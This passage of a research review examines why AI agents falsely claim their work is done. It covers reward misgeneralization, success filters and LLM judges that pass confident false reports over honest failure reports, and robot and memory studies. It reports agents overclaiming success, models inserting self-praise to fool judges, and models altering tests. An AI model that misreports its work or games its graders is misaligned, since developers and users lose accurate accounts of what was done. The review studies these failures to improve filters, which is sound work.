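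The researchers used harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, to test whether later checkpoints simply respond more to any document they read. Across four checkpoints and 14 coding tests, the models increasingly followed the grader's preference when it conflicted with that of users, leadership or an invented EU law. Their behaviour changed much less when the conflict didn't involve the grader. The trend was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

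This is strong evidence that the model's honesty came to depend on its beliefs about the grader during that run, and reinforcement learning is the most likely reason. It is less direct evidence about premature success claims, because the tests are short, come from one run, and measure broken promises and falsified figures rather than reports that unfinished work is finished. The tests also do not show that o3's real graders ever gave a high score to a false claim.

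### How accurate rewards could produce the same habit

A model could also learn to overclaim from a grader that never rewards a false claim. This would be goal misgeneralization, in which a model learns a rule that works throughout training but isn't the one its developers intended. Højmark and colleagues mention a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right.

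The intended rule for a coding agent is to write "Done" only when the work is complete. If the training tasks are easy enough that the agent always finishes, a rule of writing "Done" at the end of every session earns the same rewards. The two rules lead to different behavior only when users ask for longer jobs that the agent doesn't finish.

The same thing can happen when the agent sometimes fails in training. In 100 sessions, the model from the earlier two-round example truly succeeds in 60, falsely claims success in 16 and admits failure in 24. Suppose a perfect grader gives 1 for real success and 0 otherwise, and training compares each score with the average of 0.6. The true successes strengthen "Done" by 60 × 0.4 = 24 and the false claims weaken it by 16 × 0.6 = 9.6, for a net gain of 14.4. The honest admissions also score 0, so training weakens admitting failure by 24 × 0.6 = 14.4.

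Training thus favours "Done" over admitting failure, even though the grader never rewarded a false claim. This happens only to the extent that the model fails to distinguish finished from unfinished work. If it does distinguish them, training favours neither report when the work is unfinished, because both score 0.

Misgeneralization would explain why Smyth and colleagues needed large collections of files to produce overclaims reliably. It also fits the success of OpenAI's remedy, since an agent can say "Done" on an impossible task but can't finish the work. Greenblatt acknowledges in a footnote that misgeneralization may be part of the cause.

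But some cases suggest that the model has learned something about the grader, which a simple habit of ending with "Done" wouldn't explain. Fu describes an agent working out which tests an evaluator is likely to run, and the late o3 checkpoint kept its promises when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty.

Højmark and colleagues regard seeking the grader's approval as another unintended rule that fits the training data, but a harder one to remove. Training on more varied tasks can correct an agent that always writes "Done", because the agent loses reward whenever the claim is false. But a model that correctly predicts what each grader will reward scores as well as an honest one, so the same training may teach it only where graders check for honesty. If so, a remedy like OpenAI's would reduce false claims in situations that resemble the new tasks and leave them common elsewhere.

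### How rewards and recycled sessions can combine

Even if rewards create the habit, a success filter can strengthen it afterwards. Suppose that after reinforcement learning, a model falsely claims success in 20% of its failures, and a filter accepts these false claims seven times as often as honest failure reports. By the selection formula, 64% of the accepted failures contain false claims. If a better grader had kept the starting rate to 5%, the rate after filtering would be 27%. The better grader helps in this example, but the filter undoes much of the gain.

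Højmark and colleagues offer some evidence that imitation can instil a disposition as strongly as reinforcement learning does. To check their method, they trained a model to please its grader. They instructed gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to act on the grader's behalf, and kept only the sessions in which it did. They then removed the instruction, rewrote the model's reasoning to match, and fine-tuned the original model on the edited sessions. Redwood Research separately trained gpt-oss-120b with reinforcement learning on coding tasks, and the model learned to alter the tests.

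Both models then took the same test of coding style, in which the grader and users preferred opposite styles. Swapping which style each preferred shifted the original model's choices 29 percentage points toward the grader's preference, compared with 81 points after fine-tuning on selected sessions and 83 after reinforcement learning. The researchers chose those sessions because they pleased the grader, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary success filter would have the same effect. They also caution that the fine-tuning probably taught surface patterns rather than deep preferences.

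Reinforcement learning on live sessions combines both influences, and Cursor's two exploits developed during this kind of training. Greenblatt expects more companies to adopt it, partly to correct the overselling he describes. He thinks it could fix problems that are easy to notice. But he warns that if the reward depends on whether anyone discovers a shortcut, the training could teach models to hide shortcuts for longer.

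The explanations make different predictions about a model that goes through reinforcement learning but never trains on recycled sessions, compared with an otherwise identical model that does:

| Explanation | Prediction for the model without recycled sessions |
|---|---|
| Graders reward work that looks finished | It overclaims about as often, mainly on tasks whose graders couldn't check the work |
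| The model misgeneralizes from accurate rewards | It overclaims about as often, mainly on tasks longer or harder than those in training |
| Success filters amplify false claims | It overclaims less often, and the difference grows with each generation |
| Users expose false claims | It overclaims more often, because it never learns from users' objections |
| Rewards start the habit and filters strengthen it | It overclaims from the start, but less often than the other model |

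If the two models falsely claimed success equally often, recycled sessions would matter little, but the cause could be bad grading or misgeneralization. A developer could tell those apart by looking up the scores that false claims received during training.

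## Whether false claims pass automated filters more easily than honest reports

Training on accepted sessions amplifies false claims only if the filter accepts false successes more often than honest failure reports (a_f > a_h in the selection formula). A filter that recognised every failure would reject both. Any difference between the two pass rates therefore comes from the failed sessions that the filter wrongly accepts, and depends on how many of those end in a false claim. The two-round example assumed pass rates of 70% for false successes and 10% for honest reports. Researchers have measured several real filters, but few of their results give both rates.

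### Filters that read the agent's status

A filter that reads only a status field accepts every false success and rejects every honest failure report, because the field is the agent's own claim. The AppWorld runs that Advani analysed show what such a filter would collect.

Two of the four agent designs in those runs sometimes wrote "fail". Together they wrote "success" in 2,014 sessions, of which 1,425 had failed, and "fail" in 454, all of which had failed. False successes were 58% of these sessions, but they would be 71% of the data if a developer kept only the sessions marked "success". The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeekCoder. Newer models would complete more of the tasks and so add more true successes to the data, but the filter would still accept all the false claims of success and none of the honest reports of failure.

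The other two designs, react and plan_exec, are the ones that always wrote "success", in all 2,602 sessions that they finished, so the filter has no honest reports to remove. (They stopped without writing any status in another 2,078.)

### How many false successes reach a filter

On tau2-bench, the set of customer-service tasks, agents report in ordinary language. Advani took 9,876 sessions by eight models from the benchmark's public leaderboard. Of these, 1,730 had failed, and Advani sorted them by the completion and admission phrases in their closing messages. The admission phrases include "I cannot", phrases for handing the customer to a human, and "shall I proceed?". Some of the "honest failures" are therefore sessions that visibly stopped partway without the agent saying that anything had gone wrong.

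| Domain | Sessions | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 44% | 21% |

False successes make up about 10% of all sessions in airline and retail, and 0.4% in telecom. Only the agent can change the records in airline and retail, whereas the simulated customer in telecom can also act and check whether a repair worked. Advani suggests that this independent check may suppress false claims, but treats this as a hypothesis because the data include only one such domain, with 15 false successes.

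The phrase lists might also explain part of the gap, because they mention refunds, bookings and orders and could miss a claim about a phone. But most missed claims would end up in the ambiguous group. Even if every ambiguous telecom session were a false success, the share would be 21%, less than half the airline figure.

The share of failures that were false successes varied almost as much between models as between domains. It was 13% for GPT-5.2, roughly 30–35% for the two Claude models, 40–50% for the Gemini models and GLM-5, and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model reasons at length before it answers, but Advani found that its reasoning tended to contain arguments that an action must have worked, with no check of the records.

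In AppWorld, false successes made up 75.8% of the 1,879 failures with an informative status. The share ranged from 67% for Llama 3 to 89% for DeepSeekCoder. It was highest in the music app (94.5%) and lowest in the shopping app (65.2%), where the agent has to place an order or make a payment and a failure is harder to hide. These percentages leave out sessions that ended without a status. The two designs that sometimes wrote "fail" had 1,042 such sessions, and if all of those sessions failed, false successes made up about 49% of failures.

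### How LLM judges score the two kinds of failure

An LLM judge can read the whole session, so it could in principle reject a false claim by comparing it with the tool results. Advani tested five judges (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3-70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini) on roughly 100 tau2-bench sessions each of true success, false success and honest failure. Each judge gave a verdict on whether the agent had completed the task and a confidence level for that verdict. Advani converted these into a failure score between 0 and 1, so a verdict of "completed" with 90% confidence scores 0.1.

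Advani reports the results as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here, AUROC is the probability that the judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher failure score than a randomly chosen true success, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and ranking every pair correctly gives 1.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best score, 0.640, when it read the session without the agent's closing message. It scored 0.576 with the message included. Three of the other four judges also did better without the message, although differences this small could be chance in a sample of this size. Giving the judge a checklist, asking it to go through the session turn by turn, or removing everything the agent had written did not beat 0.640. Three judges also received the benchmark's specification of the task, which the agent never had, but Sonnet 4.5 still reached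 only 0.632. Small text classifiers that Advani trained on labelled sessions separated the two groups much better.

AUROC is not a pass rate. A judge that gave every true success a failure score of 0.1 and every false success 0.2 would have a perfect AUROC, yet its verdict would be "completed" every time. Advani doesn't report how often the judges' verdicts passed each kind of session. But the paper does show what happens when the best setup flags its most suspicious sessions for human review, and a developer could discard those sessions instead. Discarding a fifth of the sessions would still leave 75% of the false successes. The reported precision implies that it would also leave about 84% of the true successes, so this filter accepts the two at similar rates. (Nearly half the sessions in this comparison were false successes, so even a perfect judge could have removed only about 45% of them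 with a limit of one fifth.)

The comparison between false successes and honest failure reports matters more for amplification. Across all 25 combinations of judge and prompt, its AUROC was between 0.18 and 0.30, meaning the judge scored the honest report as the worse failure in 70% to 82% of pairs. The judges were right to score the honest reports as failures, but wrong to give lower failure scores to the false successes, which had failed just as surely.

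The pass rates that follow depend on how strict the filter is. As a rough illustration, suppose that the scores for each kind of session follow a bell curve of the same width, and that the judge scores the honest report as worse in 75% of pairs:

| Honest reports the filter passes | False successes it passes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.5% | 8.5 |
| 10% | 37% | 3.7 |
| 50% | 83% | 1.7 |

A stricter judge lets fewer failures into the training data, but a larger share of those failures are false claims. Real judges tend to repeat a few confidence values, so their rates would not follow these curves exactly. One could count the actual rates directly from Advani's data, since each session in the test set has a label and every judge's verdict.

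Much of the difference seems to come from wording. Three of the judges gave sessions with assertive language failure scores 0.27 to 0.36 lower than sessions with the language of admission, and Advani reports that this held whether or not the task had succeeded. However, the comparison is between different sessions, and a session that ends in an apology may also contain more visible errors.

In a smaller experiment, GPT-4o rewrote the closing messages of 50 honest failures in a confident style and left the tool calls unchanged. For example, "I'm unable to process this refund" became a statement that the refund had been approved. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as judges, each changed their verdict on 11 of the 45 sessions in which the agent had explicitly admitted failure, so the new wording alone changed about a quarter of these verdicts.

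The AppWorld results suggest that an agent's actions also affect judges' scores, since the judges there saw only a list of its calls to the apps and no closing message. In a set of 100 false successes and 100 honest failures, Claude Sonnet 4.5 again gave the honest failures higher failure scores, with an AUROC of 0.37 that fell to 0.27 as Advani supplied the task and a hint about what to check. GPT-4o ranged from 0.39 to 0.54. Every session in this set had failed, so a judge that correctly failed them all with equal confidence would score 0.5. The low AUROCs are therefore better evidence of which failures a judge rates more harshly than of Advani's conclusion that judges can't detect false success. Agents that admitted failure had more often tried to place the same order several times, which may raise their failure scores even when the judge can't see the closing message.

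Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, was the newest of these judges. A current model might compare claims with tool results more reliably, but Advani's results can't show whether it would have a weaker preference for false successes.

### How often a judge passes failed work

Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, measured the "false-pass rate", the share of failed sessions that a judge marks as successful. They consider it more important than overall agreement with the true outcomes, because a false pass certifies a broken agent while a false fail only leads to a retry. They also warn that false passes can lead developers to select worse agents.

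One 7-billion-parameter model served as both the agent and the judge. On τ-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench, the judge passed 17.3% of failed sessions when it followed general-purpose criteria. The researchers then had a language model repeatedly revise the criteria, using sessions with known outcomes, and kept the version that best matched those outcomes. With the new criteria, the same judge passed 11.5% of failed sessions.

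The difference in false passes is only three sessions, which implies that one set of criteria passed 9 of the 52 failed sessions and the other passed 6. That is a reduction of a third, although Quinn and colleagues describe it as roughly half as many false passes. With so few sessions, the difference could be due to chance. The two sets of criteria also did not differ significantly in overall agreement.

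The 17.3% rate is lower than the 70% in the two-round example, but it covers all failures together. Suppose that half of the 52 failed sessions ended in false claims and half in honest reports. If the nine passes were spread evenly, the judge would pass about 17% of each kind and leave their ratio unchanged. If all nine were false claims, it would pass about 35% of the false claims and none of the honest reports, yet the overall false-pass rate would still be 17.3%. Quinn and colleagues expect fluent narration and polished confirmations to fool judges, which would put the real split closer to the second case.

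### What checks on the outcome let through

Even an exact check of the end state can accept a session in which the agent did little of the work that should support its answer. *DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2027) measured how often this happens when agents look for faults in data systems.

In one of their examples, a dashboard shows revenue of $124 million when the true figure is $127 million. Nothing has crashed, but a table several steps upstream supplies the previous day's exchange rates. The agent must name the faulty object, and it can inspect tables, run queries, read logs and trace how data flows between tables. The researchers planted the fault, so they know the right answer and a path of evidence that leads to it. They call a correct answer grounded if the agent opened at least half of the items on that path. If an agent names the exchange-rate table after reading only the dashboard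 and a build log, its answer is correct but ungrounded.

In a pilot of 180 sessions, Kwok and colleagues examined what a filter on correct answers would accept.

| Model | Sessions with a correct answer | Ungrounded, share of correct answers | Ungrounded and correct, share of all sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 18.3% | 27.3% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 50.0% | 33.3% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5 | 81.7% | 32.7% | 26.7% |

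The filter accepts more ungrounded sessions from more capable models, mostly because those models give more correct answers. The ungrounded share of accepted sessions barely changes between GPT-5 mini and GPT-5, and for GPT-4o mini it is three of 11 sessions. On a later set of tasks with seven newer models, 15% to 23% of correct answers were ungrounded, with no clear trend by capability.

An ungrounded correct answer is not a false success, because the agent found the fault, and it is not necessarily an overclaim. Many of these answers came from error messages that revealed the cause. When someone had renamed a column, for instance, the error named that column, and in the pilot GPT-5 answered correctly every time but rarely traced the evidence. An agent that reports "the error message names this column" is honest. It overclaims only if it says it traced the fault through the pipeline when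 it hadn't. The 27–33% is not a rate of false claims, because Kwok and colleagues scored which items the agents opened, not whether their statements about the investigation were true.

Some of the ungrounded sessions may also be sound investigations. The benchmark recognises only one path of evidence per task. In 7 of the 64 tasks in the later set, an agent could follow a shortest route to the fault and still open less than half of the recognised evidence.

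Kwok and colleagues planned to fine-tune the same model on differently filtered sessions and compare the results, but they did not do so. In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter model on demonstrations that all followed the evidence path. The model then gave more correct answers, but the share of those answers that were ungrounded rose from 9.8% to 39.3% with one selection of tasks and to 29.5% with another. A model may therefore not reproduce the proportions in its training data, although the selection formula assumes that it does.

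Checks on a repair can be much weaker than checks on a diagnosis. Kwok and colleagues wrote simple scripts that filled in missing values or deleted duplicate rows without looking for the fault. At least one script passed the repair check in 51% of the 53 tasks where the fault changed the output being checked. In another set of 43 tasks, an agent that did nothing passed 56% of the time, largely because the planted fault didn't change the checked output in many of the pipelines.

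These checks ignore the agent's report, so if false claims pass more often than honest reports, the difference must come from the agent's work. An agent is more likely to report success when its patch makes the numbers look right than when it leaves them wrong, so false claims would probably pass more often. Kwok and colleagues didn't measure this.

The file reviews in OverclaimBench roughly indicate the size of such an effect. Reviews that falsely claimed to be complete found 41.8% of the planted defects, and reviews that admitted a gap found 23.2%. A filter that checked whether a review had found one particular defect would therefore pass the false claims about 1.8 times as often as the honest reports. Some or all of that difference may arise because agents admitted gaps most often on the harder task.

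### The ratios these filters imply

The next table applies these results to the model from the two-round example, which falsely claims success in 40% of its failures. The figures for the LLM judge use the bell-curve assumption, the full range of Advani's results and a filter that passes 10% of honest reports.

| Filter | Evidence | Pass rate of false claims divided by that of honest reports | Overclaim rate among accepted failures |
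|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's status field | True by definition | No limit, because no honest reports pass | 100% |
| LLM judge | Advani's rankings, converted with an assumption | About 3 to 5 | 66–77% |
| Test for one planted defect | OverclaimBench reviews, with tasks of unequal difficulty | About 1.8 | 55% |
| Exact check of the end state | True by definition | None, because no failures pass | No failures accepted |

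The ratio of seven in the two-round example is too low for a filter on the agent's status. It is probably too high for the judges that Advani tested, unless the developer sets a very strict threshold.

A developer may also apply several filters in sequence. If their errors are independent, their ratios multiply, so a judge with a ratio of 3 followed by a test with a ratio of 1.8 would favour false claims by 5.4 to 1. A status check anywhere in the sequence removes every honest failure report. A better judge or test can then let fewer false successes into the training data, but it can't restore those reports.

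## Whether training on accepted sessions teaches the false claim

A filter's pass rates determine what enters the training data, but not what a model learns from it. A direct test would be to record an agent's sessions, fine-tune the agent on those that a filter accepts, and count its false successes on the same tasks before and after. A search of arXiv, the main repository for AI papers, found no such experiment among papers since June 2025. The search didn't cover older papers, company blogs or news reports, so one may exist.

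The closest experiments each differ from this test in at least one important way. Some train robots, which don't write reports. Others train language models by rewarding their output instead of fine-tuning them on accepted sessions. Still others leave the model unchanged and store false successes in its notes.

### Robots rewarded by a judge that misses some failures

Robot simulators record what physically happened, so researchers can count real successes and convincing failures separately. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer. Before training, it succeeded in 17.2% of attempts. In another 14.1% it opened the upper drawer instead, and in most of the rest it made little progress.

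The reward came from Robometer, a model that uses eight images from an attempt to estimate the probability that it succeeded. Each training run had 40 rounds of 126 attempts. For comparison, the researchers repeated the training with other rewards, including the simulator's record of whether the task was complete.

| Reward | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-drawer failures (points) |
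|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B, another learned judge | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's record of completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer with edited images | +14.1 | +1.9 |

The changes of 1.6 and 1.9 points are within the margin of error. For the last row, the researchers redrew the images with every object the instruction didn't name in its original place, so opening the wrong drawer no longer earned anything.

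The effect also appeared on a physical arm. In 120 trials each, the original policy (the network that controls the arm) opened the wrong drawer 8.3% of the time, compared with 24.2% for the Robometer-trained versions and 10.0% for the versions trained on the simulator's record.

A developer could easily have missed this. Success went up, and Robometer seemed accurate, with an AUROC of 0.85 for telling successes from failures. But most failures were obvious. For telling successes from wrong-drawer failures, the AUROC was 0.54, close to guessing. Luo and colleagues show that the overall figure is a weighted average:

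A = λ × A_wrong + (1 − λ) × A_other,

where λ is the share of failures that involve the wrong drawer, and the two terms on the right are the AUROCs for each kind of failure. Here λ is about 0.17, so the obvious failures dominate the average.

Their explanation resembles the selection formula, with an exponential of the reward in place of the pass rate. An outcome becomes more common if it scores higher than the outcomes it can replace. Wrong-drawer attempts scored about as well as successes and much better than attempts that did little, so both became more common as training replaced the weak attempts. The researchers also used the rule to make predictions before training on a block-stacking task. It predicted more wrong-object stacks in one of three arrangements. Training raised them from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and did not raise them in the other two.

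The pooled changes imply that wrong-drawer attempts grew from 17% to 34% of failures when Robometer supplied the reward. When the simulator's record supplied it, their share still rose to about 23%, mostly because training removed other failures. So convincing failures can become a larger share of all failures even when the reward is accurate.

Opening the wrong drawer is a fair stand-in for a false success that fools a judge. On a related set of attempts, Robometer passed 89% of wrong-drawer failures and only 73% of real successes at its published success threshold. But the training was reinforcement learning on graded scores, and the judge's error was about which object had moved. The robot made no claim about what it did, so the experiment can't show whether a language model would learn to write a false claim of success.

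### Refitting a controller on accepted attempts

*When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a procedure closer to fine-tuning on accepted sessions. A simulated arm had to place a cube in a tray or stack it on another cube. A script controlled the arm and had a few adjustable settings, such as the height at which the arm released the cube. In each round the arm made 100 attempts, a filter accepted some, and the researchers refitted the settings to make the accepted attempts as probable as possible. Fine-tuning similarly adjusts a language model to make the tokens in accepted sessions as probable as possible.

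When the simulator selected only real successes for training, final success averaged 97.0%. When a vision-language model judged the attempts from images, final success ranged from 75.6% to 96.4% across eight combinations of judge, task and camera. For seven of these, the researchers had already identified a kind of failure that the judge tended to accept. Training on judge-accepted attempts reduced those failures in six of the seven, by 2.2 to 14.6 points, though usually by less than training on verified successes did. In the seventh, where the judge accepted cubes that lay on the table behind the tray, it increased them by 7.8 points.

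The harm came partly from the judge making the same mistake consistently. In a later experiment, the researchers kept the number of wrong verdicts in each batch but assigned them to attempts at random. In the setting with the cubes behind the tray, this cut the final rate of such failures from 15.4% to 1.2% and raised success from 75.8% to 92.8%. Only four of the eight settings showed a clear difference. Still, a success filter that favours confident reports makes a consistent mistake, which was the more harmful kind in this experiment.

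Another of their experiments is relevant to filters that make no mistakes. The simulator selected the training data, and a judge observed without influencing the selection. The researchers counted "hovers", attempts that ended with the cube still in the gripper above the tray floor.

| | Untrained | Refitted on all attempts | Refitted on verified successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real success | 66.8% | 66.7% | 97.0% |
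| Hovers | 15.9% | 17.6% | 1.8% |
| Hovers the judge accepted, share of hovers | 31.1% | 41.4% | 50.0% |
| Hovers the judge accepted, share of all attempts | 5.0% | 7.2% | 0.9% |

Training on verified successes made undetected hovers much rarer, but the judge missed a larger share of the hovers that remained. More of them were below the tray's rim, which hid the gap under the cube from the camera. In a separate test, the same judge accepted 148 of 160 hovers below the rim and none of 160 above it.

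The training data for that column never included a hover. Guan and colleagues suggest that the increase came from a shared height setting, which the controller used whether or not it let go of the cube. As it learned from successes to go lower, its failures also went lower and looked more like successes. They haven't isolated this cause, and refitting on all attempts produced more than half of the increase.

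A language model that trains only on real successes could similarly learn to report "Done" even in sessions that fail, and a perfect filter wouldn't prevent this. But a language model can use the tool results when it writes its report, while this controller had no separate height setting for failures.

### Models that learned to praise their own output

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a language model that learned to write assurances of success, which is a closer match to the false claim itself. The model imitates an agent's environment by predicting what the real system would return, given the session so far and the agent's next action, such as a shell command. Developers can then train agents in the imitation without running the real software.

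During reinforcement learning, an LLM judge scored each of the model's predictions on five qualities, including format and factual accuracy. The model learned to insert phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" and to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions. Its scores rose, but its predictions were no more faithful to the real environment.

The developers made three changes in response. They based part of the reward on a rule-based check that the judge couldn't influence. Self-praise earned nothing where the judge's instructions called for an exact match. Finally, they showed the judge only the prediction, without the model's reasoning. The report gives no rate of self-praise before or after these changes.

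This is good evidence that a judge can teach a language model to assert success, but weaker evidence about training on accepted sessions, because the problem arose in reinforcement learning. An earlier stage fine-tuned the model on the 7,094 of 10,250 candidate outputs that a judge selected. That stage is more like training on accepted sessions, but *Qwen-AgentWorld* doesn't report whether self-praise increased during it.

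The assurances were also in simulated tool results, not in an agent's report, which could cause a different problem. If an agent trains in a simulator that wrongly returns "completed successfully", its own "Done" will agree with the rest of its transcript, and a judge that reads the transcript may be misled too. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that write programs for robots and other machines, describes a test in which judges watched clips of a robot losing progress. Adding one log line with a false report of progress overturned correct verdicts 10 to 35 percentage points more often than adding a neutral line did.

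Yang and colleagues describe an older case in which SALMON's assistant, a chatbot, began to append evaluations that called its own answers helpful or perfect. Its developers responded by adding a principle against judging its own performance. But self-praise doesn't persuade every judge. Yang and colleagues also cite a test in which fixed persuasive answers containing no information about the task won less than 1% of comparisons with GPT-4's answers.

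*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) compares an exact checker with weakened ones for training a model to explain decisions by citing the features behind them. Training with the exact checker as the reward raised the model's average score on new cases from 0.731 to 0.871. One weakened checker tested only whether the cited features were sufficient for the decision. With that checker, the model learned to pad its list, in one case citing eight features when three determined the decision. The training score didn't reveal the padding. Padding an explanation is milder than claiming work that never happened, but here too the model learned to say more than was warranted because the checker rewarded it.

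A developer may be unable to detect such a change from the training records. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) analyses reinforcement learning in which an automatic checker supplies the reward, and argues that rising rewards can hide a growing share of outputs that exploit the checker's errors. The records contain the prompts, the responses, the checker's labels and quantities derived from them. These could all be the same whether an accepted response was correct or not, so the developer needs some independent check of the work.

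### When good answers teach a bad habit

Removing every false success from the training data may not be enough either. The LessWrong post *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* reports that training on perfectly labelled outcomes can still make a model more likely to cheat, even when the test tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks.

They produced it with a form of context distillation, which trains a model on responses written under an extra instruction, with that instruction removed from the training prompts. The final answers in the training data were honest solutions to coding problems, but some of the reasoning before them focused heavily on the tests. In a follow-up analysis, 50% of the reasoning traces mentioned a test case, 32% included a stated intention to pass the tests, and 20% identified a test case as incorrect. One likely explanation is that the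 model learned from the reasoning as well as from the answers.

This experiment resembles training on accepted sessions in that the model imitated selected examples. But it increased cheating, not false reporting, and the researchers set out to produce the effect, using an unusual procedure and only 146 examples. Developers who reuse ordinary sessions may not change the instructions in this way. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about filters that check only the end state, because the model also learns to imitate the reasoning that led there.

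### False success in an agent's memory

A false claim of success can also affect later work without any training. Many agents save notes, reusable programs or lists of finished steps and read them at the start of the next task, so a false claim saved there becomes part of the model's input.

Li and colleagues describe a single case in which one bad check damaged hundreds of later attempts. It comes from SEAR, a benchmark in which coding agents practise on simulated robot tasks. One agent had to build its own success detector, and calibrated part of it on 16 attempts. The detector then declared success on 699 later attempts and was wrong about 91% of them. Each verdict ended the attempt, and the agent saved the verdict to memory as a fact. That run scored 4.6%, compared with 15.5% and 23.6% for two other runs with the same set-up.

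The same thing can happen within a session. In *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026), agents run a series of experiments and decide what to try next. In one group of tasks, they often mistook random variation for an improvement, and 194 of 324 follow-up experiments (60%) built on an improvement that wasn't real.

*Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "false success" in a different sense. In this study, agents learned from failed attempts, without being told that they had failed, by updating their memory, their stored skills or the software around the model. The researchers reviewed the updates by hand and found false success in 19.7% to 43.8% of them, depending on the model, the method and the task. An update counted if it treated a step that had contributed to the failure as good practice, for example by recommending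 an exhaustive search that had used up the agent's budget. The agent need not have claimed that it finished the task, so these percentages are not overclaim rates.

Agents may also trust such records too much. In *Claim Laundering*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) tested models that choose an agent's next action on cases where the log reported success but the environment showed that the step had failed. The models' internal activity often distinguished failed steps from successful ones, with AUROCs between 0.77 and 1.00. But the log's influence grew in the later layers, just before the output, so the models could have evidence of the failure and still follow the log.

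People can read and delete bad memories, unlike bad weights. Bad memories also affect the agent only when it retrieves them, and they usually record something specific, such as "this placement worked", while training can change how the model reports on any task.

When Zhao and colleagues kept only the memory entries they had verified by hand, agents recovered somewhat more of the tasks they had originally failed in all five set-ups tested. On new tasks, agents in four of the five set-ups still did no better than agents with no memory.

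Automatically deleting bad skills is harder if the judge is unreliable. Li and colleagues cite an analysis of agents that drop a stored skill once its average score falls too low. If the threshold has a margin τ, and the judge passes at least (1 − τ)/2 of failures, even a skill that never works can stay above the threshold. With a margin of 0.4, this can happen if the judge passes 30% of failures. Collecting more scores doesn't help, because they all have the same bias.

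A false note in an agent's memory can also affect training. If the agent relies on the note and reports success, and the session passes the filter, that session may end up in the next model's training data. Deleting the note would then not remove its effect on that model's weights.

### Imitating the work and imitating the report

An accepted session contains the agent's work and its report on that work. In the two-round example, the overall overclaim rate fell only when the successor also learned to do more of the work.

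There is good evidence that models can learn to do tasks from checked examples. Li and colleagues' Robo-Instruct generated robot programs and rejected those that broke the rules of a simulated world. Fine-tuning on the rest raised the rate at which a 7-billion-parameter model wrote a correct program on the first try from 40.00% to 68.75%. Fine-tuning on data from an older method, Self-Instruct, raised it to 55.00%. In another project, a 9-billion-parameter model was trained first on a larger model's successful sessions and then by reinforcement learning with the simulator's success check. Its success rate in one robot environment rose from 18.1% to 71.0%, although this doesn't separate the contributions of the two stages.

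The accepted examples can also be mostly genuine. In *Training a Generally Curious Agent* (2025), another language model simulated the environment in games such as twenty questions, and an agent could sometimes get it to reveal the answer or falsely declare success. A hand check of 200 sessions counted as successful found three (1.5%) where this had happened. Most office and coding work has no known answer to check against, so a developer can't assume that as many of its accepted sessions are genuine.

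But training on successful sessions doesn't always teach a model to do the task. Li and colleagues cite an experiment on a simulated stacking task in which a 27-billion-parameter model succeeded in 3 of 50 attempts after fine-tuning on eight successful demonstrations. The same model succeeded in 46 of 50 when fine-tuned instead on three small corrections, each of which had improved the result in repeated simulator runs. Each result comes from a single training run. The corrections may have worked better because each targeted a step that did harm, whereas a successful session doesn't show which of its steps mattered.

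None of these projects reports how often the trained model falsely claimed success. Their filters relied on simulators, program checks or judges of the outcome, not on the agent's own claim or the absence of a user complaint. Their results support training on verified work, but not on sessions that a developer accepts because they end in "Done".

A model probably learns to write the closing report more easily than it learns to do the work. The report is short, much the same every time, and something the model can already write. The edits, commands and reasoning differ from task to task, although they make up most of the tokens in a coding session and so provide most of the training signal. A model could therefore learn to write the report from a few examples and still fail at the tasks. This is an inference, since no experiment has measured how quickly a model learns each part.

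The two closest results on imitation differ. The model in the LessWrong experiment seems to have learned an unwanted process from examples with good outcomes. Kwok and colleagues' fine-tuned model achieved better outcomes but did not learn the intended process. A reader could not have predicted either result from the contents of the accepted sessions alone.

On this evidence, training on accepted sessions will probably improve an agent's work on tasks where it can sometimes succeed and the filter can detect real success. The remaining failures will probably be more convincing. Whether users receive more false claims in total depends on how consistently the filter accepts them. In the robot studies, the drawer-opening robot produced a greater number of convincing failures overall, while the refitted controller produced fewer in most settings.

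## Whether better filters can remove false claims and keep honest ones

After training on accepted sessions, an agent's remaining failures tend to look more like successes. A developer who wants to keep training on past sessions therefore needs a better filter, one that rejects false claims of success and keeps honest reports of failure.

The selection formula shows why the second requirement matters. In the two-round example, the filter accepts 70% of false successes and 10% of honest failure reports. Suppose the developer adds a detector that catches 80% of false successes and raises no false alarms. The filter then accepts 14% of false successes (0.70 × 0.20). That is still more than 10%, so the ratio of false claims to honest reports grows by a factor of 1.4 per round. If the developer also raises the acceptance rate for honest reports to 50%, the factor falls to 0.28 and the ratio shrinks.

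| Filter | False successes accepted | Honest reports accepted | Change in the ratio per round | Overclaim rate among failures after one and two rounds (starting at 40%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 10% | × 7 | 82%, 97% |
| With the detector | 14% | 10% | × 1.4 | 48%, 57% |
| With more honest reports | 70% | 50% | × 1.4 | 48%, 57% |
| With both | 14% | 50% | × 0.28 | 16%, 5% |

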